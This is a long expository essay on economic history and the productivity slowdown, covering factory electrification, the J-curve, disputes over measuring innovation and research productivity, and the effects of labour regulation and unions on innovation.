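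At a meeting of engineers in 1901, Francis Crocker of Columbia University reported that electric drive often raised output by 20% to 30% with the same machines, floor space and workers. His figure came from manufacturers' accounts of their own factories, and some of the enthusiasts at such meetings sold electrical equipment, so it may be too high. National statistics also suggest that electrification raised productivity. Output per unit of capital in American manufacturing halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about 50% in the 1920s. David and Wright found that it rose most in the industries that had electrified most.

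Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899. Their share reached 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. These figures make the change look quicker than it was, because they include motors that turned old line shafts. Devine concludes that unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, became the most common form of electric drive only after the First World War. In 1926 an engineer at General Electric was still recommending group drive, in which one motor runs several machines, for many uses.

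### Why the change took forty years

David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used this history to suggest why computers had done so little for measured productivity by the late 1980s. The comparison depends on what caused the delay, and in electrification several causes reinforced one another.

David and Wright attribute the delay mainly to old factories that still worked. Few owners would scrap a steam engine and a building full of shafts that they had already paid for, just as Lancashire mill owners had kept their old mules. Electric utilities won customers much more easily among firms building new factories, and many of these factories were built in the 1920s. But manufacturers who built new factories in the 1890s had no old equipment to scrap, and most of those Devine describes still chose group drive. Something else must also have discouraged them from putting a motor on every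 machine.

One obstacle was the cost of power. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity that manufacturers generated themselves. Small firms often couldn't afford a generator and rented power from a shaft in a shared building. Steam turbines then made large power stations much cheaper to run, and the price of electricity fell sharply in real terms between about 1914 and 1917. By 1919 utilities supplied 57% of factories' motor capacity. Utilities had also come largely under state regulators instead of individual towns, which made it easier to build regional networks.

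Suitable machines were also scarce. Toolmakers had designed lathes and drills for belts and pulleys, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models for individual motors. Alternating-current motors were simpler and cheaper than direct-current ones, but engineers couldn't easily vary their speed. This mattered less once factories began using specialised machines that did one job at a nearly constant speed.

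Manufacturers also had to learn what electricity was good for. Salesmen at first promised lower coal bills, and many customers discovered only after installing motors that the larger gains came from faster production. To get those gains, a firm had to redesign its layout and the flow of work, and few firms had people who knew how. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and providing the engineering work for free.

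Kishtainy (2025) argues in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that every general-purpose technology requires this kind of reorganisation, citing the move of workers into factories as the example for steam. But according to Devine, American factories kept the same shafts and much the same layout when they changed from water power to steam, so steam's slow progress there had other causes.

Devine's explanation for the slow electrification of factories doesn't include union rules, although he didn't set out to test their effect. The timing gives little reason to add them to his explanation. Electricity's share of factory power rose by 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919, when American union membership roughly doubled, and by 25 points in the 1920s, when membership fell. Individual unions may have resisted particular changes, but electrification would have been slow even without that resistance.

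### The productivity J-curve

Time spent on reorganisation also distorts the productivity figures, producing the J-curve that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described. Statisticians record a firm's purchase of a motor as an investment. The firm's staff also create something of lasting value when they spend months planning a new layout and learning to use it, but this seldom appears in the accounts as output or capital.

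Suppose a factory employs 100 people, each of whom makes $1,000 of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and work on reorganising the factory. The ten then go back to making goods, and the new layout raises total output to $115,000 a year. The table sets productivity before the change at 100.

| Stage | Goods made per year | Know-how created per year | Measured productivity | Productivity with know-how included |
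|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100,000 | $0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reorganisation | $90,000 | $10,000 | 90 | 100 |
| Afterwards | $115,000 | $0 | 115 | 111 |

During the reorganisation, measured productivity falls by 10% because the statistics include the ten planners' wages but not the value of what they produce. Including that value, the factory produces as much as before. Afterwards, the factory owns know-how that cost $20,000 to create. If such an asset normally earns 20% a year, $4,000 of the annual output is a return on this hidden capital. Conventional accounts treat the $4,000 as a productivity gain, so they overstate the increase as 15% when the correct figure is 11%.

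Hidden investment probably explains only a small part of the rough J-curve in American manufacturing, where TFP did not grow in the 1910s and grew very rapidly in the 1920s. To reduce measured growth by one percentage point a year for a decade, hidden investment would have to rise over that decade by an amount equal to about 10% of manufacturing output. Unit drive was still rare in the 1910s, so it's hard to see how firms could have spent that much adapting to it. Most of the gains from electricity were missing from that decade's statistics because they had not happened yet.

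### Delay and blockage

Electrification was a case of *delay*, in which a technique arrives late but eventually brings its full benefit. Cheaper power and better machine tools steadily weakened the obstacles to unit drive. In a *blockage*, someone with the power to forbid a technique keeps it out of use for as long as that power lasts. The English statute of 1551 blocked the gig mill, since a cheaper or better gig mill would still have been illegal.

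While growth is slow, productivity figures alone are not enough to tell whether a new technology has failed or its benefits are only delayed. In 1919 someone who looked only at American manufacturing TFP might have concluded that electricity had failed. The share of factory power that came from electric motors would have been a better guide, because it had doubled in ten years. A delay should also end in a period of unusually fast growth as firms catch up, as happened in the 1920s.

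A constant delay in adopting new techniques lowers output but not its growth rate. Suppose new techniques could raise output by 2% a year, but each takes 30 years to come into use. Output is then about 45% lower than it would be without the delay, but it still grows by 2% a year. A delay slows growth only while it is getting longer. Anyone who blames institutional inertia for a slowdown therefore has to show that inertia increased, or that it blocked some techniques altogether.

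Delays can also do permanent damage. If an industry shrinks before it adopts a new machine, as Lancashire weaving did while it still had few automatic looms, the later gain may never come. The loss is also greater when inventors need one technique in use before they can develop the next, as when Maudslay used improved lathes to make still better ones. Suppose each round of improvement takes 20 years and raises output by 49%, or 2% a year. If slow adoption adds ten years to every round, the same gain takes 30 years and annual growth falls to about 1.3%, even though no improvement has been blocked and the delay is still only ten years.

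## The slowdown since 1970: how the measures disagree

American output per hour grew by 2.7% a year from 1947 to 1973, but by only 1.5% a year over the next two decades, according to figures the economist Chad Syverson published in 2017. Computers were spreading at the time, and Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David's comparison with electric motors suggested that the gains were late. This looked right for a while, because growth rose to 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, but it then dropped to 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015.

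Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel attributed about two thirds of the acceleration in productivity in the late 1990s to making and using information technology. John Fernald found that the slowdown after this boom began before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, mainly in industries that produced computers or used them heavily, so the crisis can't have started it. A more likely explanation is that these industries had already made their easiest gains. Productivity growth stayed slow, averaging 1.4% a year from 2005 to 2018, according to Shawn Sprague of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The computer boom lasted about ten years, compared with about fifty for the fast growth that followed electrification.

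### The stagnation thesis

Tyler Cowen argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that rich countries had used up their "low-hanging fruit", such as unused land, bright children with little schooling, and the big inventions of the late nineteenth century. Robert Gordon argued that many of the great improvements could happen only once. Travel, for example, went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet and has not become faster since. In his 2016 book he forecast that American output per hour would grow by 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040, but he expected the median person's disposable income to grow by only 0.3% a year because of an ageing population, rising inequality, weaker gains in education and public debt.

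According to Cowen and Southwood, Gordon also calculated that American economic growth fell from 3.2% a year in 1970–2006 to 1.4% in 2006–2016. The drop overstates the technological slowdown, because the second period includes a deep recession and the workforce was growing more slowly. Output per hour is a better guide, and by his figures it grew 1.62% a year from 1970 to 2014, compared with 2.82% over the previous half-century.

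*Technological stagnation*, a Roots of Progress essay by a writer who was at first sceptical of the thesis, also argues that progress has become narrower. Between the mid-nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries, new technologies transformed manufacturing, farming, energy, transport, medicine and communication. Since about 1970, only computing and communication have changed as much. Nuclear power supplies less than 20% of American electricity, although people in the 1950s expected it to become the main source of energy, and supersonic passenger flights ended in 2003. The essay concedes that it makes little sense to exclude computers and then complain that nothing else has changed, since inventors move to whichever field offers the most. But a revolution in one field has to be very large to make up for the loss of several others.

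The slowdown thesis applies to rich countries and to progress per person. Cowen and Southwood point out that total world output has recently grown by 3% to 4% a year, probably faster than in any earlier century, because countries such as China and India have been catching up. More people than ever can therefore afford to do research, even if each one contributes less.

### Whether output statistics miss more than they used to

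Mokyr replies to Gordon and Cowen that statisticians designed measures such as gross domestic product (GDP) for "a wheat-and-steel economy", while services now make up 70% to 80% of output. LED lights last 30 to 50 times as long as old bulbs. If a household that used to buy 30 bulbs at $1 each now buys one LED for $5, it gets the same light, but statisticians record a fall in output unless they adjust for quality. Mokyr thinks this kind of error is growing, because statisticians miss more of the value of new products when those products arrive faster.

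Mokyr also suspects that earlier growth was slower than it looked. *Slow productivity growth* (2025) quotes him as noting that past industries used the environment without paying for it. Replacing a fossil-fuel power station with a wind farm can now lower measured TFP. If the wind farm's electricity costs 15.5 cents a unit instead of 15, measured TFP falls by about 3%, even though the wind farm avoids climate damage that the accounts never recorded. Mokyr expects the slowdown to end once firms have fully adopted new general-purpose technologies such as AI and gene editing.

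Gordon replies that GDP has always missed much of what consumers gain from new goods, such as electric light and antibiotics. A constant error would not change the size of the slowdown. If statisticians missed half a percentage point of growth a year before 2004, the error would have to rise to 2 points a year after that to explain the whole drop in growth from 2.8% to 1.3%.

Several studies have tested whether unmeasured gains grew enough to explain the slowdown. Syverson calculated that US output in 2015 was about $3 trillion lower than it would have been without the slowdown after 2004. Published estimates of what people gained from the internet and related technologies fell far short of that. Growth also slowed in dozens of other countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that made or used more digital technology. It should have been larger there if unmeasured digital goods were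 the cause.

David Byrne, Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf corrected the price indices for computers and related equipment in 2016, which made the measured slowdown in labour productivity larger. Statisticians had missed some of the improvement in this equipment all along, but the United States made more of the equipment before 2004, so the corrections added more to growth in the earlier years. Philippe Aghion and co-authors estimated how much growth statisticians miss when a new product replaces an old one. They found that the missing growth was about half a percentage point a year between 1983 and 2013 and increased little after 2005.

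The slowdown of the 1970s is harder to confirm or explain away this way, because the economy was then shifting towards services, whose output is hard to measure. Zvi Griliches estimated that hard-to-measure industries grew from about half of the American economy in 1947 to about 70% in 1990. If statisticians missed one percentage point more growth a year in these industries than elsewhere, the shift would explain only 0.2 points of the 1.2-point fall in measured growth.

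Some measurement errors overstate growth. Cowen and Southwood cite estimates that unpaid household work was worth 37% of GDP in 1965 but 23% in 2017. When a family starts paying for meals and childcare it used to provide itself, GDP rises by more than the family's real consumption. Counting household work as output would lower measured American growth over that period by about 0.2 percentage points a year. Mokyr is probably right that the statistics understate progress, but there is only weak evidence that they understate it much more than they used to.

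### Huebner's peak in 1873

Lists of inventions avoid the problems of GDP, and one such list led to a much gloomier conclusion than Gordon's. Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a history of science and technology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans, and divided the number in each year by the world's population. The resulting rate of innovation peaked in the decade around 1845 and fell throughout the twentieth century, despite better education and the invention of the computer.

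He then fitted a curve to the yearly data from 1453 to 2003:

r = 15.11 × P^0.3078 × exp(−0.00001732 × [P^0.3078 × (t − 1832)]²)

Here *r* is the number of important developments per year for every billion people, *P* is world population in billions and *t* is the year. If the population were constant, this would be a bell curve centred on 1832. Population growth distorts the curve and moves its peak to 1873.

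Huebner estimated the level of technology by multiplying the rate by population and adding up the results over time. He called the total over all time, past and future, the economic limit of technology. He calculated that humanity had reached 85% of this limit in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. He also projected that by 2024 the rate would fall below three developments a year per billion people, which was the highest rate during the Dark Ages.

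The limit follows largely from the choice of a bell curve, which falls towards zero on both sides, so the total under it is finite whatever the data look like. Huebner justified the choice by arguing that without a limit, the rate per person should rise exponentially, since each invention gives people more to build on. But if the world made 30 important developments every year for ever while its population doubled, the rate per person would halve even though technology would never reach a limit.

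Population growth accounts for much of the decline. Huebner's formula gives about 16 developments per billion people in 1873 and about 5 in 2004. World population grew nearly fivefold in between, so the yearly total rose from about 21 to about 34. Most of the added people lived in poor countries, where few had the chance to invent anything. Huebner accepted that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth. To address the problem of poor countries, he looked at patents granted to Americans and found that the number per person had peaked in 1916 (other accounts of his data say 1915) and had fallen since, apart from a rise in the 1990s.

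*Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005) reports objections to Huebner from John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation. Huebner's patent series had fallen by half by 1985 and recovered to 75% of its peak by 1999, and Smart said more recent data brought it to 95%. He also argued that much progress happens out of sight. A Model T and a Toyota Prius have very different technology under the bonnet, but a list of major inventions may count the car only once.

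Huebner had argued that leaving out minor improvements would strengthen his case. His source listed 37 separate events from space shuttle missions, and removing the repeats would make the recent decline steeper. Both men could be right about their own examples, because the result depends so much on what an editor thinks worth listing. The list also dates from 2004, so the usual bias against recent inventions affects its last decades.

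Patents no longer support Huebner's bell curve. In 2019 the Patent Office granted about 167,000 patents to American residents, or roughly 500 per million people, compared with no more than about 430 in 1916. This is weak evidence that inventiveness has recovered, because a specialised appeals court set up in 1982 strengthened patents and later rulings made software easier to patent. To check Huebner's main forecast, someone would have to extend the list of events beyond 2003 using the same criteria. Even if the rate has fallen to three important developments a year per billion people, a world of eight billion would still produce about 24 a year, slightly more than in 1873.

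Huebner suggested another explanation, that people were approaching the limits of the human brain rather than of technology. In that case, he wrote, inventions such as artificial intelligence might raise the rate of innovation again.

### Whether papers and patents have become less disruptive

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that scientific papers and patents had become much less *disruptive*, meaning less likely to make earlier work obsolete. They analysed about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with the *CD index*, which looks at what later authors cite:

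CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

*F* is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references. *B* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *R* is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. Park and his co-authors usually counted citations over five years.

Suppose ten later papers cite a new paper, its references, or both. If six cite only the new paper, two cite both, and two cite only the references, the new paper's disruption score is (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4. Most of the later papers don't cite the older work, so the new paper looks disruptive. If instead one cites only the new paper, seven cite both, and two cite only the references, the score is −0.6, and the new paper appears to extend older work. Scores range from −1 to 1. The average for papers in the physical sciences fell from 0.36 in 1945 to about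 zero in 2010, and the average for drug and medical patents fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010.

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) attributed the trend mainly to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, *B* and *R* are both zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Suppose real scores always average 0.02, but the share of records without references falls from 10% to 1% as databases improve. The overall average then falls from about 0.12 to 0.03, although papers have not become less disruptive.

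A fault in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 from the published histograms, although the original analysis included them. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, the decline for papers almost disappeared. When they removed the patents with the same score, the decline for patents became much smaller. They also checked 100 papers and 100 patents that supposedly had no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents had some.

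Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics had used a poor database for much of their analysis. About a fifth of the records they could match were not research, and a search turned up 456 *For Dummies* guides and several books by Dr. Seuss. The original study's database contained 48 of the 100 papers the critics had checked by hand, and had recorded references for 45 of them.

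Their more important reply is that the decline persists when papers without references are excluded. Average disruptiveness then fell by about 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they adjusted for missing references with the critics' own statistical model, the score for papers fell by 0.082, nearly the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize. This is still much smaller than the fall in the original averages, but the model also adjusts for other changes in how authors cite, so missing references may not explain all of the difference. The index did decline, but probably far less than the *Nature* paper reported.

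The index could still fall for reasons other than a decline in disruptive work. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) cites an estimate that citations in science grow by about 5% a year. Longer reference lists tend to increase *R*, the number of later papers that cite only the older work. If *R* in the first heart-surgery example rises from 2 to 12, the score drops from 0.4 to 0.2, even though later papers cite the new paper exactly as before.

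Researchers have tried leaving *R* out of the formula, with conflicting results. Park and colleagues still found a decline. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) found that the trend without *R* resembled the paper's own measure of how widely papers connect distant fields. It separated this trend from the rapid growth in *R*.

In February 2026, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, by Wu, Wu and colleagues, listed 105 studies, most of which reported a decline in disruptiveness. The list provides less independent evidence than its length suggests, because Park, Leahey and Funk helped compile it and many of the studies apply similar indices to the same databases. The studies that don't use citations are stronger evidence. One examined the wording of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its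 peak by 2010. However, AI research papers became more disruptive after 2014, but another study found a decline in AI patents.

One of the listed studies found that the share of papers with a positive score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. The average may therefore have fallen only because ordinary papers multiplied, as minor patents did in Britain after 1800. This could also explain why Kelly and colleagues' count of breakthrough patents rose after 1980 while the average CD score of patents fell.

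By June 2026 the argument had moved on to whether the index measures innovation at all. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) criticised a paper in *Science* that had used the index to link older scientists with less disruptive work. The critique argued that people cite papers for many social reasons, so a citation pattern alone cannot show that one idea has replaced another. This objection would apply to every version of the index, however complete the data.

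### Additive growth

There may also be less of a slowdown in TFP than economists think. Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth* that they have wrongly compared TFP with growth at a constant percentage rate, when it grows by a roughly constant amount each year. If American TFP is set at 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year since. That increase was 2.45% of TFP in 1947, but only about 1% sixty years later, when TFP had reached about 2.5.

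Philippon compared exponential and additive growth in total factor productivity (TFP) by imagining two forecasters in 1983, each with data back to 1947. The exponential forecaster expects TFP to keep growing by the same percentage each year, and the additive forecaster expects it to keep growing by the same amount. If TFP starts at 1 in 1947 and rises by 0.0245 a year, it reaches about 1.88 in 1983. The exponential forecaster then expects another 88% increase, to 3.54 in 2019, while the additive forecaster expects an increase of another 0.88, to 2.76. Actual TFP stayed much closer to the additive forecast. Both models had fitted the data before 1983 about equally well, so only the later data could distinguish them.

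He repeated the exercise with ten-year forecasts for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, and the additive model did better in every country. The exponential model's errors were typically 30% to 60% larger. TFP rose in nearly a straight line even in Taiwan, which is famous for its rapid growth. Some slowdowns remain under the additive model. Yearly gains in TFP fell by more than half after 1990 in both the euro area and Japan.

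Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, compared the two models with Bayesian statistics, which update the probability of each model as new data arrive. They initially gave the additive model a probability of only 10%. American data up to 1960 barely changed this, but the probability later rose close to 100%, where it stood in 2022. The evidence for China was ambiguous. They could not rule out a model in which the yearly gains grow, but more slowly than under exponential growth.

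The additive model fits longer periods only if the yearly gain is allowed to jump at certain dates. Philippon finds such jumps around 1930 in the United States, and around 1650 and 1830 in Britain. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can look much like an accelerating curve. A forum thread, *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear*, mentions a critique that concluded exponential growth fits long-run data better in a fair comparison. According to that critique, the additive model's advantage in recent data comes more from its assumptions about random errors than from the shape of growth.

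Philippon attributes the jumps to new general-purpose technologies and puts the chance of another at 0.5% to 1% a year. That implies a chance of roughly 12% to 22% in any 25-year period, although an estimate from three jumps is very uncertain. His model predicts that without another jump, growth rates will fall towards zero. Living standards would still rise by a larger amount each year, because more productive economies also accumulate more capital. With a constant population, the American economy would grow by 59% between 2020 and 2060, whereas the exponential model predicts that it would double.

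### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached the opposite conclusion. In a 2001 essay he proposed a "law of accelerating returns", under which each generation of technology helps people build the next one faster. He predicted that progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the rate in the year 2000. Bailey reports that Kurzweil's evidence included the growth of the internet and the falling costs of computing and DNA sequencing. Kurzweil also predicted that by 2050, $1,000 would buy as much computing power as all human brains combined.

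Computing has become cheaper very quickly. Mokyr cites a half-joking estimate that an iPhone made with the technology of 1957 would have cost $150 trillion. But Kurzweil chose his series because they were growing fast, so they are poor evidence about technology in general. A list that included passenger aircraft, which are no faster than they were fifty years ago, would look less impressive. Falling costs alone also don't show how much research it took to achieve them.

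Even very fast progress in computing adds little to national productivity while the industry is small, as was true of cotton in Britain. Computing adds more only when other industries use it to raise their own productivity, as many American firms seem to have done between 1995 and 2004. Kurzweil's series are consistent with the slow growth that followed, because they measure what computers can do, while TFP measures how much the whole economy produces from its labour and capital.

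The table compares the main measures. Most of the falling measures are percentages, averages or amounts per person, while most totals are steady or rising.

| Measure | Dates | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of American output per hour (Syverson) | 1947–2015 | Falls after 1973, rises from 1995 to 2004, then falls again |
| Growth rate of American TFP (Philippon) | 1950s–2010s | Falls from about 2% to 0.5% a year |
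| Yearly gain in American TFP (Philippon) | 1947–2019 | Steady |
| Yearly gain in euro-area TFP (Philippon) | 1947–2019 | Falls after 1990 |
| Growth rate of total world output (Cowen and Southwood) | Nineteenth century to 2010s | Rises, with a setback after the financial crisis |
| Important developments per head, worldwide (Huebner) | 1873–2003 | Falls |
| Important developments per year, worldwide (Huebner's curve) | 1873 and 2004 compared | Higher in 2004 |
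| American patents per head | 1916–2019 | Falls until about 1985, then rises above the old peak |
| Breakthrough patents per year (Kelly and colleagues) | 1980–2010 | Rises |
| Average disruptiveness of papers (Park and colleagues) | 1945–2010 | Falls, by a disputed amount |
| Number of highly disruptive papers (a study listed by Wu and colleagues) | 1965–2020 | Steady |
| Computing power per dollar (Kurzweil) | Twentieth century | Rises very fast |

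## Why progress slowed: harder ideas or rigid institutions

Productivity growth in rich countries slowed after about 1970, although far more people were doing research than before. Some economists conclude that ideas have become harder to find, so each further percentage gain in technology takes more research than the last. Others think ideas are no harder to find, but institutions stop firms from using them or discourage researchers from looking. If ideas are harder to find, countries that draw on the same science and engineering should slow down together, whatever their laws. If rigid institutions are to blame, growth should fall most where governments tightened the rules and recover where they relaxed them.

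### Many more researchers for the same growth

The best-known evidence for harder ideas comes from Bloom and colleagues, who compare growth rates with the effective number of researchers, meaning research spending divided by skilled workers' pay. Suppose a company's research budget rises from $1 million to $4 million while a scientist's salary doubles from $100,000 to $200,000. The budget could once hire 10 scientists and can now hire 20, so the effective number of researchers has doubled. This measure treats money spent on laboratories and computers as if it had been spent on hiring researchers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that readers often overlook this and think the claim is about a headcount.

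Computer chips are the clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a steady pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of dozens of semiconductor firms and found that the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, therefore fell by 94%, halving about every ten years.

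Research productivity can fall this far even where the returns to research effort (r) are high. Research effort on chips grew by about 6.7% a year and chip density by 35%. When growth is steady, technology grows r times as fast as research effort, so r was about 5. The same calculation gives about one third for the whole American economy. With an r of 5, progress on chips would have accelerated if research effort had grown as fast as chip density, but research effort grew far more slowly.

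Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier draft of the study, objects to treating constant percentage growth as normal. Chips in 2014 were about 3 million times as dense as in 1971, so doubling their density meant adding 3 million times as many transistors. Measured by transistors added, each researcher achieved more than 150,000 times as much in 2014 as in 1971. The percentage measure is better if users gain about as much from each doubling as from the last. With either measure, the industry needed many more researchers to keep doubling density every two years.

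Research productivity declined similarly in the other cases. Average yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life gained from lower cancer mortality with the number of published clinical trials. Each trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. By this measure, research productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen more than 20-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, so research productivity has halved about every 13 years.

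Bloom and colleagues studied single fields because national research productivity can fall even when no product has become harder to improve. This happens if the number of products grows and researchers spread out among them, so that each product gets the same research effort as before. The declines for chips and crops rule out this explanation in those fields. However, a field can mature while new ones open up, so the fields together may be doing better than each does alone. The national figures account for new fields, but they also depend most on TFP, which is a flawed measure.

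### Less able researchers

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, attribute a substantial part of the decline to who becomes a researcher. The people with the most talent for research tend to choose it first, so as the sector expands, it has to recruit people less suited to the work. Suppose 100 researchers each make one discovery a year, and the sector then hires 100 more who each make half a discovery. Output per researcher falls by 25%, even though ideas are no harder to find.

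Ekerdt and Wu used data on earnings in different sectors to estimate this effect and concluded that researchers' average ability had fallen a good deal. This part of the decline lasts only while research takes a growing share of the workforce. But it is unlikely to explain most of the chip case. Even if every researcher added since 1971 had been only half as good as the original ones, effort adjusted for ability would have risen 9.5-fold, and research productivity would still have fallen by nearly 90%.

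### More patents but less growth

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth, which assumes that ideas turn into output at a constant rate. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues measured separately how well research spending produced patents and how well patents predicted growth. To do this, they linked patents to census records of American private firms from 1977 to 2021.

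Patents per dollar of research spending rose over the period. Earlier economists had found a decline, and Fort and colleagues find one too when they look only at publicly listed companies. But those companies' share of patents fell from 63% to 55%, and manufacturing's share of breakthrough patents, identified by Kelly and colleagues' text comparison, fell from 73% to 12%. Studies limited to listed companies or manufacturers therefore missed a growing share of what American firms invented. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay based on a 2025 version of the study, reports that firms now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977.

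Extra research spending also seems to yield more patents than it used to. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% typically obtained about 2.5% more patents, compared with about 4.7% more by the 2010s. These are correlations within firms over time, so something else could have raised both spending and patents. But that influence would have to have grown stronger over the decades to explain the increase.

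The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken either. The part of that growth not explained by the firm's own patents fell, especially after 2002.

These results contradict Bloom and colleagues less than the title suggests, because the two teams measure different things. In the idea production function, the percentage growth that each researcher produces varies with A^(−β), where A is the stock of ideas, while the number of new ideas each researcher finds varies with A^(1−β). If β is 0.5 and the stock of ideas quadruples, each researcher finds twice as many new ideas but produces half as much percentage growth. Patents per dollar can therefore rise even as exponential growth gets harder to achieve.

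It is much harder to reconcile with the β of about 3 that Bloom and colleagues' national figures imply, at which quadrupling the stock would cut ideas per researcher by 94%. But this comparison assumes that one patent always represents the same amount of technology, and American patents became easier to obtain and defend after 1982. Fort and colleagues reply that if patents had become less valuable, their link with growth would have weakened.

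They don't establish why the rest of growth fell. One possibility they mention is that firms gain less from one another's ideas than they used to. That could happen because knowledge has become more specialised or because firms guard it better, so their result doesn't necessarily mean that institutions are to blame. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Goldschlag works, argues that if Bloom and colleagues are right, adding many AI researchers would be enough to produce rapid productivity growth. It then uses the results of Fort and colleagues to question whether Bloom and colleagues are right.

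*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for American manufacturing between 1976 and 2018. The return on research spending rose sharply, but the resulting knowledge went out of date faster and rivalry between firms increased. Individual firms can therefore earn high returns on research while the economy grows slowly. For example, if a new design brings a company $10 million of sales, $8 million of it taken from competitors, the research pays off for the company but adds only $2 million to the industry's sales.

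Asterisk argues that markets now reward more productive firms less than they used to. National productivity is an average in which larger firms count for more, so it depends on whether the most productive firms expand as well as on how productive each firm is. Suppose an industry has two equally large firms with productivity levels of 100 and 150, for an average of 125. Both then improve by 10%, to 110 and 165. If their shares stay equal, the average also rises by 10%. If the more productive firm's share shrinks from 50% to 35%, the average rises by only 3.4%, to about 129.

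According to Asterisk, Ryan Decker and co-authors found a change of this kind in American census data. The typical firm's productivity grew as fast as before, but less productive firms gained market share. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates attributed most of the related decline in competition to lagging firms no longer catching up with the leaders. Asterisk concedes that nobody knows why. Possible causes include market power, regulation, poor finance, and labour rules that make it expensive for good firms to grow.

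### The French threshold at 50 employees

French labour law offers a good test of that last possibility, because a company that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council, share profits with its staff and follow a more elaborate procedure for mass redundancies. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below the threshold. Firms normally innovate more when outside events raise demand for their products, but firms just below 50 employees respond much less.

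In a working-paper version, the team fitted a model to these patterns and estimated that the rule lowers French innovation by about 5.4%. Four fifths of the loss comes from firms innovating less intensively, and the rest from a shift towards smaller firms and from fewer new ones.

The rule discourages only small improvements. Suppose reaching 50 employees costs a firm of 48 people €40,000 a year. A minor improvement that would take the firm to 52 employees and earn €25,000 is not worth making, but a major invention that would take it to 90 employees and earn €400,000 still is. In the data, the negative effect appears only among patents that later patents rarely cite and whose text is less novel. Aghion and colleagues also find that the rule steers firms towards inventions that replace labour.

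The evidence depends on knowing firms' true size, which some employers conceal. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) studied this problem in France in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*. If a rule applies from 50 employees, a company with 53 can avoid it by reporting 49, without giving up any growth. If many firms do this, a model that relies on reported sizes may misjudge the burden of regulation.

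### American union elections and the Rust Belt

American workers usually form a union by winning a vote at their workplace. *Do Unions Affect Innovation?* (2017), by Daniel Bradley, Incheol Kim and Xuan Tian, compares firms where the union narrowly won with firms where it narrowly lost. If 51% of the workers voted yes at one firm and 49% at another, the two were probably much alike before the vote. A simple comparison of firms with and without unions would mislead, since unions are more common in older industries.

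Three years after the election, firms where the union had won produced 8.7% fewer patents, and their patents received 12.5% fewer citations. These firms cut research spending, and some of their productive inventors left. This fits the hold-up problem that Bean and Crafts studied in Britain.

The design works only if neither side can control a close result. In 2017, Brigham Frandsen found signs that the results of close union elections were not effectively random, because employers and unions can challenge individual ballots. The estimate also covers only unions that bargain with one company at a time, so it is weak evidence about national agreements like Sweden's.

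Alder, Lagakos and Ohanian (2023), in *Labor Market Conflict and the Decline of the Rust Belt*, attribute a much larger effect to bad relations between unions and managers. The share of American manufacturing jobs in the Rust Belt, the old industrial region around the Great Lakes, fell from about half in 1950 to about a third in 2000. In their model, the threat of strikes lets workers win higher wages than they could elsewhere. Companies therefore invest less in the region, its productivity grows more slowly, and jobs move to other states. This conflict accounts for half of the fall in the region's share of manufacturing jobs in the model.

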